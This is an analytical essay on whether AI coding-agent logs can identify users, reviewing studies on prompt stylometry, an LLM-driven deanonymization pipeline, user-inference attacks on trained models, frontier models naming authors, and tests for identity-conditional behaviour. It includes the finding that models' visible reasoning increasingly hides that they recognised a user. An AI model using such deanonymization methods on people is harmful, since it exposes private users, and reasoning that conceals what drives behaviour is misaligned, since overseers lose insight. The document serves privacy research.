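Prompts are much shorter than programs, and people write them to get something done. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested whether people can still be identified from their prompts. It used 20,680 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users. It included only the opening prompt of each conversation, because people tend to pick up the model's wording as a conversation continues. Half of the prompts were shorter than 98 characters.

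In each round, the system learned from 16 prompts by each of about 828 users and then had to identify who wrote prompts it hadn't seen. The best version combined a method that counted words and word pairs, giving rare ones more weight, with a method that compared meanings. It identified the right user 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess. The counting method alone was right 63.0% of the time. Ten general measures of style, such as average word length and the share of punctuation, were right 24.9% of the time.

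The open-set results were much weaker. For this test, Patel and colleagues added prompts from about 206 outsiders the system had never seen. The equal error rate, which is the error at the cutoff where the system rejects known users as often as it accepts outsiders, was 42.1% for the combined system and 38.1% for word counts alone. At a stricter cutoff that accepted only 1% of outsiders, word counts recognized 16.6% of the known users' prompts. If one prompt in 100 came from a known user, at best about 14% of the accepted prompts would be genuine.

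The 42.1% error rate is still better than it looks. The system compared a known user's prompt with that user's own profile, but it scored an outsider by the closest of all 828 profiles, which gave the outsider 828 chances to resemble someone. With random similarity scores, the error rate would be about 99%, not 50%.

The same detail undermines one of the paper's main findings. Patel and colleagues report that, paradoxically, the ten style measures distinguish users strongly across the population but identify them poorly. Their evidence for strong distinction is a statistic that measures the distance between the average scores of known users and outsiders but ignores which average is higher. In the same results, known users outscored outsiders in only about 28% of comparisons, so the measures separated the groups in the wrong direction. With only ten numbers per profile, an outsider's profile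 will usually be close to that of some known user.

#### Topics, templates and shared addresses

Much of the 64.2% could come from what people ask about. A user who opens every conversation with the same block of instructions, or who only asks about one video game, is easy to match. Patel and colleagues started from the users with the most prompts, who seem especially likely to reuse templates. They don't describe removing near-duplicates or separating the training and test prompts by topic or date. Accuracy also rose from 57.2% to 65.9% as they expanded the vocabulary from 5,000 to 100,000 terms, which added rarer terms that often belong to a particular subject.

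Their paraphrase test supports the same conclusion. Having a language model reword each test prompt cut accuracy from 64.2% to 42.9% and raised the equal error rate to 70.3%. With more than 800 users to choose from, that accuracy is still hundreds of times better than chance, so much of the signal survived, although Patel and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint "vanishes entirely" when somebody rephrases a prompt. The topic is the most likely explanation for what survived. Replacing adjectives and adverbs with synonyms made almost no difference, since the nouns and verbs stayed the same.

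Whether the match between Varga's sessions comes from topic or style would matter only once she moved from the tide parser to a new project. This experiment can't show how much accuracy would remain then.

The user labels are another weakness. WildChat distinguishes users by a hashed IP address, a scrambled version of the number that identifies an internet connection. Several people can end up under one label if they share an address at home or in an office, and one person can have several labels if their address changes. Patel and colleagues argue that such errors only make identification harder, so the true accuracy must be higher. This is plausible for shared addresses. But if addresses change often, each label covers prompts from a short period, when the user was probably working on one thing, and that would make matching easier. Without verified accounts, there's no way to tell which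 effect is larger.

### Facts that people mention in passing

Lermen and colleagues mostly ignore writing style and look for facts. In one experiment, they started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the correct matches because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles. Before the test, a language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers.

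The method has four steps:

1. Extract. A language model reads everything a person has posted and writes a short profile with details such as jobs, places, interests and remarks made in passing. From Varga's log it might note a Lua program for tide gauges, late hours and a time zone one hour ahead of UTC.
2. Search. Another model converts each profile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar profiles get similar numbers. The program then retrieves the 100 closest candidates.
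3. Reason. A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 or declines to choose. If it chooses somebody, a stronger model examines that pair in detail.
4. Calibrate. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the analyst accepts only matches above a cutoff. A higher cutoff means fewer matches and fewer mistakes.

At 90% precision, this method found 68.3% of the people when searching 1,000 candidates and 55.2% when searching all 89,000. At 99% precision, it found 45.1%, while a version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method found 0.1%. The search step alone found 4.4% at that precision, so most of the gain came from having a model examine the candidates.

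The people in this test had publicly linked their accounts, so they may be easier to find than most. Lermen and colleagues partly avoided that problem by splitting Reddit users' histories in two and matching the halves. In one test, they left a one-year gap between the halves so that current events couldn't reveal a match. Among 10,000 candidates, the method still linked about a third of the users at 99% precision.

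In another test, the profiles covered only the films that people had discussed in different forums, with their opinions, estimated ratings and dates. The method found just 8.5% of users among 9,781 candidates at 90% precision. Recall ranged from 3.1% for people whose two profiles had one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more. So this kind of linkage depends on how much the two profiles overlap.

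Matching on facts also works better than matching on style when the author may be missing from the candidate pool. In the Reddit test with the one-year gap, a version of the method without the final ranking step found about 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, even when only one record in 10,000 had one. A few people mention such an unusual combination of facts that a false match is very unlikely.

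The material closest to agent logs is a set of interviews that Anthropic partly redacted and published, in which an AI system asked 125 scientists how they use AI in their work. Lermen and colleagues had an agent with web search try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11, and nine appeared to be right, although the researchers had to judge this by hand. Similar searches on forum profiles cost between $1 and $4 each. A coding session about a public project could be easier to trace than an interview because the code may be online.

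### How well these results transfer

**Number of candidates.** A large provider has millions of users, far more than any of these studies. In the test with prompts, accuracy fell as the group grew, though more prompts per user made up for some of the loss. These are the results of Patel and colleagues for word counts:

| Users | 5 prompts each | 10 prompts each | 20 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
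| 100 | 55.0% | 66.9% | 76.9% |
| 1,034 | 38.7% | 57.3% | 62.3% |

If the last column kept falling at the same rate, it would reach about 5% at ten million users. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate from their Hacker News test in a similar way and estimate 27% recall at 90% precision among 100 million candidates. Both projections are crude, but they suggest that facts identify people in a large crowd more reliably than wording does.

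An analyst wouldn't have to compare wording across every candidate, though, because filtering by a rare programming language such as Lua would already rule out most of them. A bigger problem is that many of a provider's records will have no match, because new people sign up and others have kept their sessions out of the training data.

**Text per user.** *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) analyzed 89 recorded coding sessions, in which users typed a median of six messages of about 82 characters each. Three such sessions contain about as many prompts as Patel and colleagues' classifier had for each user. But most of those prompts would be follow-ups like Varga's "no. thats still local time", and Patel and colleagues left follow-ups out. They also tested one prompt at a time, while an analyst could pool all the prompts in a session. A user with several hundred sessions should provide more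 than enough text.

The stylometry studies assume that the named author wrote the code. In about 40% of SWE-chat's sessions, the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, so a classifier might learn the agent's style rather than the user's.

In the closest experiment, Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on programs that other software had restyled to hide who wrote them. Out of 100 pairs of programs by the same person, GPT-4o recognized 84 before the restyling and 32 after it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro recognized 67 before and 17 after. An agent replaces more of a person's habits than this software did because it writes the program from scratch, though it isn't meant to hide anyone.

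**Change of project.** *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2020) criticizes earlier datasets because each author's training and test samples came from the same work context, often a single project, while different authors worked on different projects. A classifier can then score well by recognizing the project instead of the author. Choi and colleagues' GitHub results may have this problem too, because the study used single-contributor repositories and doesn't describe keeping the sample and the unknown program in separate projects.

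A person's habits can also change over time, even on one project. So a high score within one project doesn't predict whether an analyst could still link Varga's sessions after she switched from tide gauges to web shops. The Reddit test with the one-year gap gives some reason to think an analyst could, but those users had written hundreds of comments about their lives and interests, and a coding session contains much less personal detail.

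The older studies underestimate how easy it is to link raw agent logs to a user, because file paths in those logs can contain usernames. Contest programs normally contain no file paths, and Lermen and colleagues deliberately removed usernames. In raw agent logs, an analyst can search for a username such as `mvarga`. If only one user has that name, the search also solves the open-set problem, because it finds nothing when the author is absent. If ten people share it, the analyst has ten candidates to tell apart, far fewer than in most of these studies. The results for style and facts apply mainly to logs with the usernames removed, or to sessions that ran in containers.

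### What remains when the agent writes nearly everything

Varga's wording is distinctive even when she writes no code. Kim and colleagues show that a short description can capture it. Their system replays a recorded session with a different agent and a simulated version of the user, and computes a style profile from the messages the real user typed. The profile records the language, usual message length, capitalization, final punctuation, backticks around code, and words such as "please", "pls" and "thanks". Varga's would include short messages, lowercase openings and an occasional "pls".

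Sixteen people tried the system on their own sessions, and 13 agreed that their simulated selves worded messages as they would. They marked 49% of the individual replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as unlike them. These ratings measure imitation and don't show that a profile can identify someone, since a profile that suits one user may suit thousands of others. Adding the profile raised the similarity between simulated and real replies only from 51.8 to 53.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the resemblance came from what the user wanted and objected to.

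The table gives rough judgments of how well each cue would survive if an agent wrote all the code.

| Cue | Where it comes from | If the agent writes all the code |
|---|---|---|
| Username in paths | The user's computer | Unchanged |
| Name and email address in git | The user's settings | Unchanged |
| Project and subject | The user | Unchanged until the project ends |
| Language and libraries | The user, or the agent in a new project | Mostly survives |
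| Custom commands, such as `/reviewer` | The user or the team | Survives |
| Wording of prompts | The user | Survives, in small amounts |
| Layout and names in existing files | Whoever wrote the files | Fades as the agent replaces old code |
| Structure of new code | The agent | Mostly lost |

The order in which a person works may be another surviving cue. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* finds that patterns in the repository history of student projects helped identify authors when the finished code revealed little. An agent log records the process in much more detail, including when the user interrupts, asks for tests or insists on a new branch. No study appears to have measured how distinctive those habits are.

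If somebody removed Varga's username, name and email address, the project would probably be the best way to link her sessions. Once she moved to a new project, an analyst would have to rely on her choice of tools, her working habits and a few hundred characters of typing per session. Those might be enough to identify her in a small team, but the open-set results suggest they would rarely be enough among a million users.

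## What training can store about one user

A model trained on Varga's session records doesn't necessarily learn to link them, even though an analyst might be able to. Training only rewards accurate next-token prediction, so a model will connect `mvarga` with Lua only if the connection improves its predictions and comes up often enough to learn.

### Why prediction rewards the link

When training data comes from many users, the best possible prediction is an average over them, weighted by how likely each one is to be the user in the current session:

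$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_u p(u\mid\text{context})\;p(\text{next}\mid\text{context},u)$$

The first factor is the probability that the session belongs to user $u$, given the text so far. The second is the probability of the next token if it does.

Suppose the text so far makes it 80% likely that the user is one particular fan of Haskell, a fairly rare programming language. That person starts 90% of new projects in Haskell, and everybody else starts 1% of theirs in it. The best prediction for Haskell is then

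$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.01=0.722$$

or 72.2%. A model that ignored the cues to the user would predict about 1%. At this point in the session, its average loss would be 4.8 bits, compared with 0.85 bits for the best prediction, so the link saves almost 4 bits.

A learned link between a user and their preferred languages and tools improves prediction only when the rest of the context leaves the answer open. Once the folder contains Haskell files, any competent model will predict more Haskell, whoever the user is. The link therefore helps at a few points in a session, such as the choice of a language for an empty folder or the first guess at how to run the tests. It helps very little with a user who chooses the same languages and tools as most people.

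The formula describes the best predictions, but a network can approximate them without storing anything like a list of people. It could predict nearly as well with just an association between the string `mvarga` and Lua.

Removing the account ID also has little effect, because the context in the formula is the text of the session. Removing the ID doesn't change that text, so every term stays the same.

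### What a real model needs in order to learn it

A real model has limited capacity and may see each session only once or twice, so it won't learn every association that would help. Repetition across sessions matters most. Within one session, the model can copy the user's name and see the language in the open files, so storing the link between them helps little. Storing it helps only in a new session, where the name appears before the language does.

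In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran what seems to be the closest controlled test. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch and planted extra texts in the pretraining data, some of them many times. Some of these texts were chats in which each speaker had a random username and played a persona, a character whose traits the chat reflected. Given a username and ten personas to choose from, the trained models did little better than guessing. They did better when given a persona and ten usernames, where the larger model picked the right username 34% of the time at best, for chats it had seen 64 times.

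A coding agent would have to infer a person's habits from the username, which is the direction that failed. But the task is easier in agent logs, because the chats only implied the personas, while in Varga's sessions Lua files actually appear after `mvarga`. The planted biographies in the same experiment are a better comparison because they stated their facts outright. After training on 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing fact about a person almost perfectly when the prompt gave most of the others, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. At high repetition, a version trained on reworded biographies instead of exact copies did better on the name-only test. A user's sessions resemble the reworded biographies, since each session is different but many repeat the same facts.

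Wei and colleagues also measured three conditions that affect all kinds of memorization:

- **Model size.** The larger model memorized texts after fewer copies.
- **Dilution.** The same planted texts left a weaker trace in 500 billion tokens of training data than in 100 billion.
- **Timing.** The models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and they retained texts from the last quarter best.

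Commercial models are much larger than these, which makes storage more likely, but they also train on far more data, which makes it less likely. Fine-tuning on transcripts comes after pretraining, and that timing probably also favors storage, although the timing experiments covered only pretraining of the smaller model.

Which links a model can learn depends on which tokens it is trained to predict. If a developer trains only on the agent's messages and tool calls, the model can still learn to link the name to the language, but Varga's "pls" is only context. The model may learn what users who write that way tend to want, but it isn't trained to write that way itself. If the developer trains on every token, the model is also trained to predict the username from the prompt that came before it.

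A reward carries much less information than a transcript. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), the scores from $k$ pass-or-fail attempts at a prompt provide at most $k$ bits of useful information. They provide less when the result is predictable, so if 95% of attempts pass, each score provides about 0.29 bits. Supervised fine-tuning has no score to separate the useful parts of a text from the rest, so the model has to absorb many details that don't help with the task. The link between a username and a programming language can easily be one of those details. Reinforcement learning would teach the model that link only if the score depended on it, for example because Varga kept rejecting programs in other languages.

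### Testing a model for traces of a user

User inference tests from outside whether a developer trained a model on a person's data, using fresh samples from that person. The samples don't need to include any text from the training data, so a positive result means the model learned something about the person that carries over to new text. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) were the first to try this on large language models, in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*.

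Their test compares two models, the fine-tuned one and a reference model that hasn't trained on the person's data, such as the same model before fine-tuning. For $m$ fresh texts, it computes

$$\hat T=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

If the fine-tuned model assigns one of Varga's new emails 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, that email contributes 2, the natural logarithm of 7.4, to the average. The test classifies her as having been in the training data if the average exceeds a chosen cutoff. It needs the reference model because any model assigns a high probability to bland text, whoever wrote it.

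This is a likelihood-ratio test of which of the two models is more likely to have produced the fresh texts. Kandpal and colleagues use this question because there is no standard way to test whether a model belongs to the set of all models trained on Varga's data. For the question they use, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test catches more true cases at the same rate of false alarms. They also treat the texts as independent of one another, although some, such as replies in the same email thread, are not.

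#### When a trace is detectable

Kandpal and colleagues prove limits on how large the average can get for an ideal model, one that has learned everybody's habits perfectly:

$$\log\alpha_u+\mathrm{KL}(D_u\,\|\,D_{-u})\;<\;\bar T\;\le\;\alpha_u\,\chi^2(D_u\,\|\,D_{-u})$$

$\alpha_u$ is the user's share of the training data, $D_u$ is the distribution of the user's texts, and $D_{-u}$ is the distribution of everybody else's. KL and $\chi^2$ measure how different the two distributions are. KL averages, over the user's texts, the logarithm of how much likelier each text is under $D_u$ than under $D_{-u}$. $\chi^2$ gives far more weight than KL does to features that are common for the user and rare for others. A user's trace is therefore easier to detect if they contributed a lot of data or unusual data, and it can't be detected reliably if they contributed neither.

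For example, suppose each text reveals only whether a project is in Haskell, which is the case for 90% of the user's texts and 1% of everybody else's. The KL divergence is then 3.8 nats and the $\chi^2$ divergence is 80.

| User's share of the data | Lower limit | Actual average | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −3.1 | 0.077 | 0.080 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −10.0 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |

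A preference for Haskell is easy to detect in a team of 20 but leaves essentially no trace among a million users, where a unique string can still be detectable. Suppose all of a user's sessions contain a project name that appears in only one in a billion sessions from other people. The KL divergence is then 20.7. Even if the user contributes only a millionth of the data, the lower limit is 6.9, so the ideal model assigns the user's new sessions about a thousand times the probability that the reference model does. Real models fall well short of this ideal, especially with strings they have seen only a few times, but the calculation suggests that the usernames and project names in agent logs could matter more than all of a user's preferences combined.

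#### What the experiments found

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, on text from half of the users in each of three collections and kept the other half as outsiders. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen user from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outsider. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Collection | "Users" | Median texts per user | AUROC |
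|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 279 | 88% |
| CC News articles | 2,839 websites | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 144 | 56% |

The ranking fits the theory because each Enron sender contributed a much larger share of the data, and emails contain names and signatures. Even on the Enron data, the test performed less well at strict cutoffs. It correctly flagged 27.9% of the people in the training data when it wrongly flagged 5% of outsiders, but only 4.4% when it wrongly flagged 1%.

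The most relevant result for agent logs may be that, during fine-tuning, the models kept getting better at predicting new texts by users in the training data but got worse at predicting new texts by outsiders. The models hadn't trained on either set of texts, so they were adapting to the users themselves, or at least to the subjects they wrote about. Kandpal and colleagues didn't give the models any information about which texts came from the same user.

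Using a larger model did not make the test more effective. The AUROC on CC News was 65.8% with 125 million parameters and 65.3% with 1.3 billion. The larger model predicted articles better overall, but it improved about as much on unfamiliar websites as on familiar ones. This differs from the *Hubble* result on memorized texts. Neither experiment included a model close to the size of today's commercial ones.

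#### Canary users

A canary user is an invented user whom researchers plant in training data to measure what the model learned. Kandpal and colleagues made 180 of them by taking real users and inserting one phrase from each user's own writing into all of that user's texts. A five-token phrase raised the AUROC on CC News from 63% to 69%, and a ten-token phrase raised it on Reddit from 56% to 65%.

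The path `/home/mvarga/projects/` is probably at least five tokens long and appears in nearly all of Varga's sessions, so every user with a distinctive username is like a canary in this respect. The comparison isn't exact, because the test scores whole texts, including the phrase. The score could rise because the model predicts the phrase better, even if it has learned nothing else about the user.

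#### What reduced the traces

Kandpal and colleagues tried five ways to protect users:

| Measure | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Clipping gradients, which caps how far one text or batch can move the weights | None |
| Stopping training early | Little: 95% of the final AUROC was there after 5% of training on CC News and 18% on Reddit |
| Using 5 texts per canary user instead of 100 | AUROC on CC News fell from 77% to nearly 50% |
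| Removing a user's duplicate texts | AUROC on CC News fell from 65.7% to 59.1% |
| Example-level differential privacy | AUROC on Enron fell from 88.1% to between 64.7% and 67.9% |

Clipping, which caps large gradients, failed because the canary users' texts didn't produce larger gradients than ordinary texts. Early stopping would have required ending training while the model was still improving at its task.

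Limiting the texts per user worked best, but it is practical only when a developer has many other users to draw on. It also requires knowing which texts belong to the same person, so a provider that unlinks sessions from accounts too early can no longer count each user's texts.

Example-level differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any single text can influence the model. It made the model's predictions noticeably worse and protected users only partly, because a person with 279 emails can still influence the model a little through each one. At the strictest cutoff, the test detected between 8.8% and 10.3% of people, up from 4.4%. With roughly 68 people in the training data, that is a difference of only three or four people. User-level differential privacy would limit a person's whole contribution, but in 2023 it did not yet scale to large language models.

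#### Later tests

*Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (Liu, Zou and Zhu, 2026) improved the test and applied it to software developers. Its method compares each fresh text's score with the scores of people known not to be in the training data, caps the influence of any single text and averages the results. With 50 developers of the Chromium browser in the training data, each contributing 16 comments, the AUROC was 63%. For Reddit accounts with 16 comments each, it was 65%. What the model had learned about people also carried over slightly to their later writing. When the training comments came from before 2014 and the test comments from later, the test caught 8.4% of the Chromium developers in the training data, at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 4.9% of outsiders.

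Liu and colleagues used only the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) provides related evidence for other models. Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text had mostly failed on large language models, but Puerto and colleagues made them work on pretrained and fine-tuned models by pooling weak evidence across whole documents and collections. They tested texts that the models might have trained on, not new ones, so their success shows memory of a collection but not necessarily of its author.

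Pooling many texts by one person helps less than it would if the texts were independent. With independent texts, a score that gives an AUROC of 53% on one text would give about 59% on ten and 99% on a thousand. But when Kandpal and colleagues went from one article per website to 50, the AUROC rose only from 62% to 68%.

No published study appears to have repeated the fresh-sample test on a model as large as those companies now sell. The best evidence about those models comes from asking them who wrote a given text.

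### Writers whom current models can name

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked them to name its author. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples to compare, so they had to rely on what was stored in their weights. This test is much closer to the situation of a model starting a new session than the matching experiments of Lermen and colleagues, who supplied the candidates.

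The largest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, and Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, for 49%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, was right for 5%. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so the models couldn't have memorized who wrote each review and must have recognized the reviewers from other writing, such as published papers.

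Reddit is a better comparison for coding sessions because its users are mostly private people with usernames. Desai and colleagues collected new comments and counted how often each account had posted in the same forum over the previous year. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of the comments. Its accuracy was 2% for accounts with no earlier posts there, 13% for those with 1 to 50 and 69% for those with more than 500. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 13% in an anthropology forum to 79% in a C++ programming forum. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text from programming forums.

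#### Familiarity

The researchers also gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate from 0 to 3 how familiar it was with that person. For the ICML reviewers, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3 and none of those by people it had rated 0. On Reddit, Claude Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its success better than the number of posts did. Fable tried each Reddit comment five times and was right every time for 93% of comments by the most familiar users and 0.4% of those by unfamiliar users.

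More reasoning mainly improved accuracy for accounts that Fable rated a little familiar, from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. Accuracy stayed near 90% for very familiar accounts. For unfamiliar ones, it was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. A test that allows little reasoning can therefore miss a weak association that the model has stored. Coding agents often reason at length before they act, which makes them more likely to recall such associations.

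#### Subject, style and rewriting

Part of this ability is linking researchers to their topics. Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 34 recent papers on language processing. Given only five keywords and asked to guess who works on the topic, it named an author of 12% of the papers. It named an author of 53% when given the title and abstract, and of 76% when given the full text and asked who wrote it.

Rewriting tests separate the two kinds of cues more directly. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. Opus's accuracy at naming the author then fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on a set of private reviews, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers. For 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus, it named the author of 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 after. Subjects and ideas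 seem to be enough to identify an author who is very familiar to the model.

Agent logs are limited as a source of such cues because the agent wrote most of the text. The models named the author of only 1% to 4% of public reviews that a detector labeled as AI-generated. Those reviewers presumably supplied at least some of the ideas, as a programmer does for an agent.

#### From a username to habits

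Naming an author means going from text to a name, whereas a coding agent that finds `mvarga` in a path would have to start from the name. Desai and colleagues tested this direction in one experiment by giving Opus only a username and a forum, having it write two comments in that user's style, and then asking it who had written them. For 166 accounts that Opus had called familiar and had also identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of the imitations to the right account in 45% of cases. For 149 accounts that it had neither called familiar nor identified, it attributed none of the imitations correctly.

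This goes well beyond the *Hubble* result, in which an 8-billion-parameter model could infer almost nothing about the persona from a username alone. One weakness of the test is that Opus both wrote the imitations and judged them. The imitations may also have reproduced a user's favorite subjects instead of their style, although for a coding agent the favorite subjects and tools are what matter.

### Recognition without naming

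A model can use what it has stored about a person without naming them. In the mixture formula, the probability of each user affects the next token, but the model doesn't have to output that probability.

Refusals make naming tests even less informative. Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues ran it through Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the API. The weights were presumably the same, so the difference came from how often the model refused. If a company trained its models not to identify people, they would name fewer people in a test even if they still recognized them.

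In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues looked for recognition in behavior instead. They ran Claude models in Claude Code, which includes the account's email address in the text the model reads, and changed only who the user appeared to be. The folder name and a short memory file matched the invented situation. Some of the 280 identities were well-known AI researchers, and others had the same employers but made-up names.

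When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's stated confidence in its own decisions dropped by 5 percentage points. Made-up colleagues caused smaller drops, so part of the effect must come from what the model has stored about particular people. The model's visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The true rate may be higher, because the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning for the Claude Sonnet models in that test.

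Across 24 models from several companies, newer ones generally mentioned the user less often in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning and the latest Claude and GPT models in less than 3%, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%. The changes in behavior did not shrink in the same way, so reading a model's reasoning is an increasingly poor way to tell whether it has recognized someone.

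These people are famous, and the experiment supplied their names and employers. It shows that a name in the context can silently activate stored associations, but it doesn't show that a model has such associations for a private user. Whether it does depends on how much of that user's text it was trained on.

### Ten sessions and a thousand

If Varga has contributed ten sessions and never published anything under her username, a current model has probably stored nothing usable about her. Perhaps only one of those sessions began in an empty folder, in which case learning the link between `mvarga` and Lua would have reduced the model's total prediction loss by about 4 bits over the entire training run. With five texts per canary user, Kandpal and colleagues' test performed close to chance. Liu and colleagues found a weak trace with 16, but their training data included only 50 developers, while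 a large provider has millions of users.

The 13% accuracy for Reddit accounts with 1 to 50 posts may not be a counterexample, because those counts cover one forum over one year, and the same account may have written thousands of comments elsewhere. Similarly, Varga's ten sessions may not be the only data about her that the model was trained on. If she has used `mvarga` on GitHub for a decade, the model may already associate the name with Lua from pretraining. Keeping her sessions out of the training data would then make little difference.

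If Varga had a thousand sessions and a hundred of them began with a new project, the link would have saved nearly 400 bits, and training would have rewarded it a hundred separate times. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized who wrote most comments from accounts with more than 500 posts in a forum, and nearly all of Varga's sessions would also repeat the same username. A large model trained on all of them could plausibly associate `mvarga` with Lua and tide gauges. It would be less likely to learn her phrasing, because she typed so little of the text and developers often don't train on prompts. The link would also be weaker if the provider used only a small sample of her sessions, or used them only for rewards.

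Heavy users can also affect light users who share their usernames. Suppose ten people are called `mvarga`. One has contributed a thousand sessions and chooses Lua for 90% of new projects, while the other nine have contributed ten sessions each and choose it for 1%. If the name appears in a new session and nothing else distinguishes them, the best estimate from the training data is a 1,000 in 1,090 chance, or about 92%, that the user is the heavy one, and about an 83% chance that the project will use Lua. A new user with that name who has contributed no sessions could therefore get Lua by default.

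## What counts as treating a user differently, and how to test for it

If a coding agent starts Mira Varga's new project in Lua without asking, it may have recognized her username, or it may have read an old note in her home directory about her preferences. The result would look the same to her, so telling the two apart takes an experiment. No published study appears to have run the full experiment on a model trained on agent transcripts, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately, mainly on chatbots and medical questions.

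### The definition

Behavior is identity-conditional if it changes when a researcher changes only the cues to who the user is. The researcher keeps the task, the files and the instructions the same, runs the agent many times under each of two identities, and compares the results. In symbols, the behavior is identity-conditional if

$$P(Y\mid x,\;c=u)\;\neq\;P(Y\mid x,\;c=v)$$

Here $Y$ is a feature of the output, such as the programming language the agent picks, and $x$ is everything the researcher keeps the same. The cues $c$ point to user $u$ in one condition and to user $v$ in the other. The formula compares probabilities because an agent often produces different output from identical input, so one Lua project for `mvarga` and one Python project for `mszabo` could easily differ by chance.

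The comparison has to exclude the username itself. An agent working in `/home/mvarga` writes that path in its commands, so its output changes slightly whenever the name does. Replacing every name with the same placeholder before scoring removes this difference.

Some cues can't be swapped because the task depends on them. An existing project in Lua suggests that the user is Varga, but the agent also needs to take it into account to do the task well. The test works for cues that the task doesn't depend on, such as the username, the email address and, with more difficulty, the user's phrasing. The effect doesn't have to be harmful to count, so a convenient default to Lua counts as much as worse code does.

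To show that a model recognizes users from their sessions, a test must also find that the effect is specific to people whose sessions the developer trained on. If the model favored Lua for `mvarga` just as strongly before that training, it probably learned the link from her public code. If it favors Lua equally for strangers with similar names, it is reacting to the kind of name.

### Four look-alikes

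Coding agents adapt to the project they open and to instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`. Claude Code automatically reads one called `CLAUDE.md` at the start of a conversation (*Agentic Much?*, 2026). When such a file is outdated, its effect can be hard to tell apart from memory of the user. Suppose Varga moved a project from Lua to Python a year ago but never updated its instruction file. If the agent now writes a new module in Lua, it would look like it remembers her old sessions, because none of the current code is in Lua.

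But agents can follow outdated files closely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents ran more tests when an instruction file was present, so these files can also affect how carefully an agent works. If the file is the reason for Varga's Lua module, changing her username will make no difference.

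A product's memory feature can make a model treat a user differently even if the model learned nothing about her in training, because the feature stores facts from earlier sessions and adds them to the text the model reads. This explanation is hardest to rule out when changing the username also removes the memory. Suppose Varga creates a second account on her laptop, `mszabo`, repeats a task and gets Python instead of Lua. The tool kept a note that she prefers Lua in her old home directory, which the new account doesn't use, so the missing note could explain the whole difference.

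Reading the output for signs of the note may not help either. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) presents attacks that use a model's output to predict whether a particular memory was in its context. At the same rate of false alarms, these detected 1.7 times as many cases as a language model that judged the output. A better approach is to vary the name and the memory independently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does this for chatbots, with 13 combinations of user profile and earlier conversation, some deliberately mismatched. Varga would need only four combinations, testing each of the two usernames with and without the note.

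Providers can also route accounts to different models, for example according to the user's plan. Swapping names within one account usually rules this out, but the name itself can affect routing. Suppose a security researcher's username is `malware-lab`, and a safety filter flags the name and sends the request to a weaker model. Changing the username would then change the quality of the code. This makes the product's behavior identity-conditional even though no model has recognized the user.

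Someone who suspects routing can check which model is answering. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified all ten models behind code names from their one-word answers to more than 90 questions. Giving a model a made-up persona lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, so a coding agent's long built-in instructions would probably lower it too. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) instead uses pairs of small coding tasks and compares decisions such as how the agent checks its own changes.

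A model may also react to the gender, nationality or skill that a name or writing style suggests. In *Language Models Model Us*, GPT-3.5 predicted a writer's gender correctly 86% of the time and their ethnicity 82% of the time from about 300 words of a dating profile. This is a problem for the username test because Lua comes from Brazil. A model might choose Lua slightly more often for `jsilva` than for `jsmith` without having seen a session from either. If a real `jsilva` in the training data happened to prefer Lua, the difference would look like recognition.

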